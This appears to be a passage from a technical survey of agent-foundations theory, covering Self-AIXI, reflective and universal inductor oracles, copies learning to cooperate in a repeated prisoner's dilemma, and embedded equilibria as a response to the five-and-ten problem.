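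The 2016 paper also addressed the grain-of-truth problem for players who don't know the game. These players use *Thompson sampling*, which means they pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act as if it were true. Wyeth and colleagues, whose 2025 paper is an extended version of the 2016 one, say the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which Bayesian players know the game and take the best action.

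Wyeth and colleagues supply that solution with a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs over this class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Players may randomise in this equilibrium, although Bayesian reasoning does not require them to. Players that use Thompson sampling also converge to approximate Nash equilibria in unknown games. The new version also extends the oracle to programs with more than two possible outputs.

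A player that always takes the action it rates highest evaluates an untaken action as AIXI does, by its effect in each environment the player considers. This value is always defined, but it may be wrong, and a player that never takes the action may never discover the error. Thompson sampling reduces this risk because the player sometimes acts on a hypothesis under which the action looks good. Conditional oracles can't yet provide the class of environments these players consider, because that class is infinite and Taylor's existence proof covers only finite sets of programs.

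### Relying on self-prediction

Reflective AIXI plans its whole future, whereas *Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, plans one step and predicts its later actions. Self-AIXI has one set of beliefs about its environment and another, its self-model, about which policy it is following. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts.

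Each such choice slightly improves on the predicted behaviour. As the self-model learns that the agent makes these improvements, it predicts future ones too, so the agent in effect looks further and further ahead. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under additional assumptions.

One assumption is that the agent's actual policy is among those it considers. Catt and colleagues did not construct a class of policies that satisfies this. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using reflective oracles, as do Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) in concurrent work, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

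The self-model may predict that the agent will do worse than it could, but the other main assumption is that this shortfall is not much larger after an untried action than after the actions the agent normally takes. Otherwise the agent may avoid a good action because it expects to blunder afterwards. Taylor's three-bill agent fails in a similar way, because A refuses to pass when it expects B to choose the $5.

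Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable sets of hypotheses meet this condition. Meulemans and colleagues refuted the conjecture for Solomonoff's prior. In their counterexample, an agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, relies on its self-model after that, and never settles on the best response to its own beliefs. Agents that plan further and further ahead as time passes don't need the condition.

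### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself and about its environment are separate, so it never treats its own action as evidence about the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two in hypotheses called *universes*, each of which is a probability distribution over the whole history of the agent's actions and percepts. The agent reweights the universes after every action and every percept. Joint AIXI does the same, but Meulemans and colleagues choose the class of universes so that the agent belongs to it.

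The agent values an action by conditioning on it. If every universe is deterministic, taking an action rules out all the universes in which the agent does something else, so the agent acts as if its action decided which universe it lives in. Meulemans and colleagues also considered the causal alternative, in which only percepts change the weight the agent gives each universe. They prefer conditioning because it lets similar agents cooperate, and because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

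They construct the class of universes in two ways. The first uses reflective oracles, which treat a program that may run forever as if it always returned an answer. The probabilities they assign to these answers are partly arbitrary and become part of the agent's predictions. The second uses a new device, the *reflective universal inductor oracle*, to avoid this problem.

Given a history, a bit and a threshold *p*, the new oracle answers whether a predictor ρ assigns the bit a probability above *p* after that history. The predictor is the weighted average of all the programs in the class, and those programs may query the same oracle. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random when the probability is exactly *p*, and a program can estimate the probability by trying different thresholds. Programs that produce no further output add nothing to ρ.

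Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for every prior that gives each program a positive weight and that an ordinary program can approximate from below. They don't know whether the oracle for a given prior is unique. The construction also has two costs:

- Before each bit of output, a program must compute a limit on its number of queries without consulting the oracle. Exact planning over an endless future can take infinitely many queries, so the agents have to approximate it, with a horizon that grows and an error that shrinks.
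- The prior is built into the oracle, so all agents that use it share the same prior. Reflective oracles allow agents with different priors.

With either oracle, a universe that contains these agents belongs to the class, so their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Each agent's predictions about itself and the others converge to the true probabilities along the history that actually occurs.

To define the values of actions it doesn't take, the agent must also meet a condition that Meulemans and colleagues call a *grain of uncertainty*, which requires it to give every finite history a positive probability. It does so if its hypotheses include a universe where everything happens at random. All conditional probabilities are then well defined, but the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. If the agent almost never predicts an action, that action's value still comes from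 the universes that gave it the highest probability, as happened with the counterfeit bill.

### Copies that learn to cooperate

In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cares only about the current round. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the cooperator nothing. Neither agent knows that the other is its copy, and each initially assigns probability *α* to the other being a copy and 1 − *α* to it following a randomly drawn strategy.

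An agent gets 2 if it cooperates with a copy of itself and 1 if it defects. Against any other player, it gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever that player does. It therefore cooperates when it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

Suppose both have defected so far, and let *m* be the chance that a randomly drawn strategy would have defected in all of those rounds. A copy would have matched the agent's record with certainty. The probability that the other player is a copy is then

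α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

Suppose that 5% of strategies always defect against a defector, and that in each round half of the others still defecting cooperate for the first time. After *k* rounds, *m* is 0.05 + 0.95/2^k. If *α* is 0.1, the probability that the other agent is a copy is about 40% after three rounds and just over 50% after four. The agents defect in the first four rounds and cooperate in every round after that.

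If *α* is 0.04, the probability rises towards 45% but never reaches 50%, so the same two agents defect forever. More rounds don't help, because a copy that defects looks exactly like an independent player that always defects. COEDT players that submit identical queries don't need such a prior to cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that *α* should be large because a universe with two copies of one agent is simpler than one with two different agents. If each agent takes about *n* bits to describe, Solomonoff's prior gives the first universe a weight of roughly 2^−n and the second roughly 2^−2n. They prove that under this prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They call the strength of this connection the degree of "functional similarity", but admit that it would also measure a connection between agents that are unlike each other.

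The players' choices are correlated for a different reason here than under COEDT, where players share a random draw of the oracle. The oracles of Meulemans and colleagues answer every call independently, and in each universe of the example the players choose independently once the history is fixed. An agent's choice is evidence about the other's only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in.

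A causal agent can learn to behave in the same way if it may consider any environment. Meulemans and colleagues give such an agent a hypothesis, with initial weight *α*, that the environment copies its action. When *α* is large enough, the agent also learns to cooperate, but it does so because it falsely believes that its choice causes the other player's choice.

### Beliefs about moves nobody makes

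Once the agents are certain to cooperate, the value of defecting is again 0/0. Meulemans and colleagues, like Taylor, define it using limits. Their *conditional completion* takes a sequence of distributions that approach the agent's final beliefs and give every action a positive probability, and uses the limits of the conditional probabilities. As under COEDT, this can support mutual cooperation if the players' rare defections coincide.

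A *subjective embedded equilibrium* consists of a policy and completed beliefs for each player. Each policy must be a best response to its player's beliefs, and those beliefs must give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens. The concept combines Kalai and Lehrer's work on players with private beliefs with the dependency equilibria that Spohn proposed in 2003. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in repeated games, their agents get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty.

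The equilibrium can still contain the original error of the five-and-ten problem. Suppose an agent takes the $5 and receives $5 with probability 1 − ε, and takes the $10 and receives nothing with probability ε. As ε goes to zero, the agent becomes certain to take the $5 and is right about everything that happens, but it values the $10 at zero. When agents have to learn what rewards their actions bring, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs.

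Limits alone therefore don't solve the five-and-ten problem. COEDT also needs the world program to stay the same in all the nearby distributions, so that an agent that takes the $10 there receives $10. In the repeated games that Meulemans and colleagues study, the players know their own payoffs, so they can't make the five-and-ten error, although they can be wrong about how the other player would respond. For the general case, their paper suggests adapting more active exploration methods, such as Thompson sampling, and leaves this to future research.

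An *embedded equilibrium* restricts the beliefs by giving all players the same account of what an unexpected action would mean. This account is a distribution *q* over universes, which describes how the players' policies might be related. If *v* is what really happens, the players use the limit of

(1 − ε) × v + ε × q

as ε shrinks. Actions that sometimes happen get their values from *v*, and actions that never happen get theirs from *q*.

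In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if, under *q*, the other player also defects at least half of the time when one player defects. Every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is also an embedded equilibrium, for a *q* in which the other players' policies stay the same when one player deviates. If all players in a repeated game start with the same beliefs, their behaviour approaches an embedded equilibrium. If they start with different beliefs, they may reach a subjective equilibrium that does not match any embedded equilibrium.

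Taylor's definition accepts a COD if at least one suitable sequence leads to it, while an embedded equilibrium depends on the one sequence that *q* determines. Relying on a single sequence removes much of the freedom that made COEDT's results in games so varied, but someone has to choose *q*, and a poor choice can bring back the problem in Taylor's three-action counterexample, where A always passes and B settles for 1/2 although it could have 1. This can happen if A and B are two players who receive the same payoff and *q* contains, besides the actual universe, one in which they choose independently and A passes only 40% of the time.

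B never chooses 1 in the actual universe, so if it did choose 1, it would conclude that it was in the other universe. It therefore values choosing 1 at 0.4 and keeps choosing 1/2. This happens because *q* replaces A's actual behaviour whenever B considers an action it never takes. Small independent mistakes would disturb A's behaviour only slightly, so A would still pass almost every time and B would choose 1.
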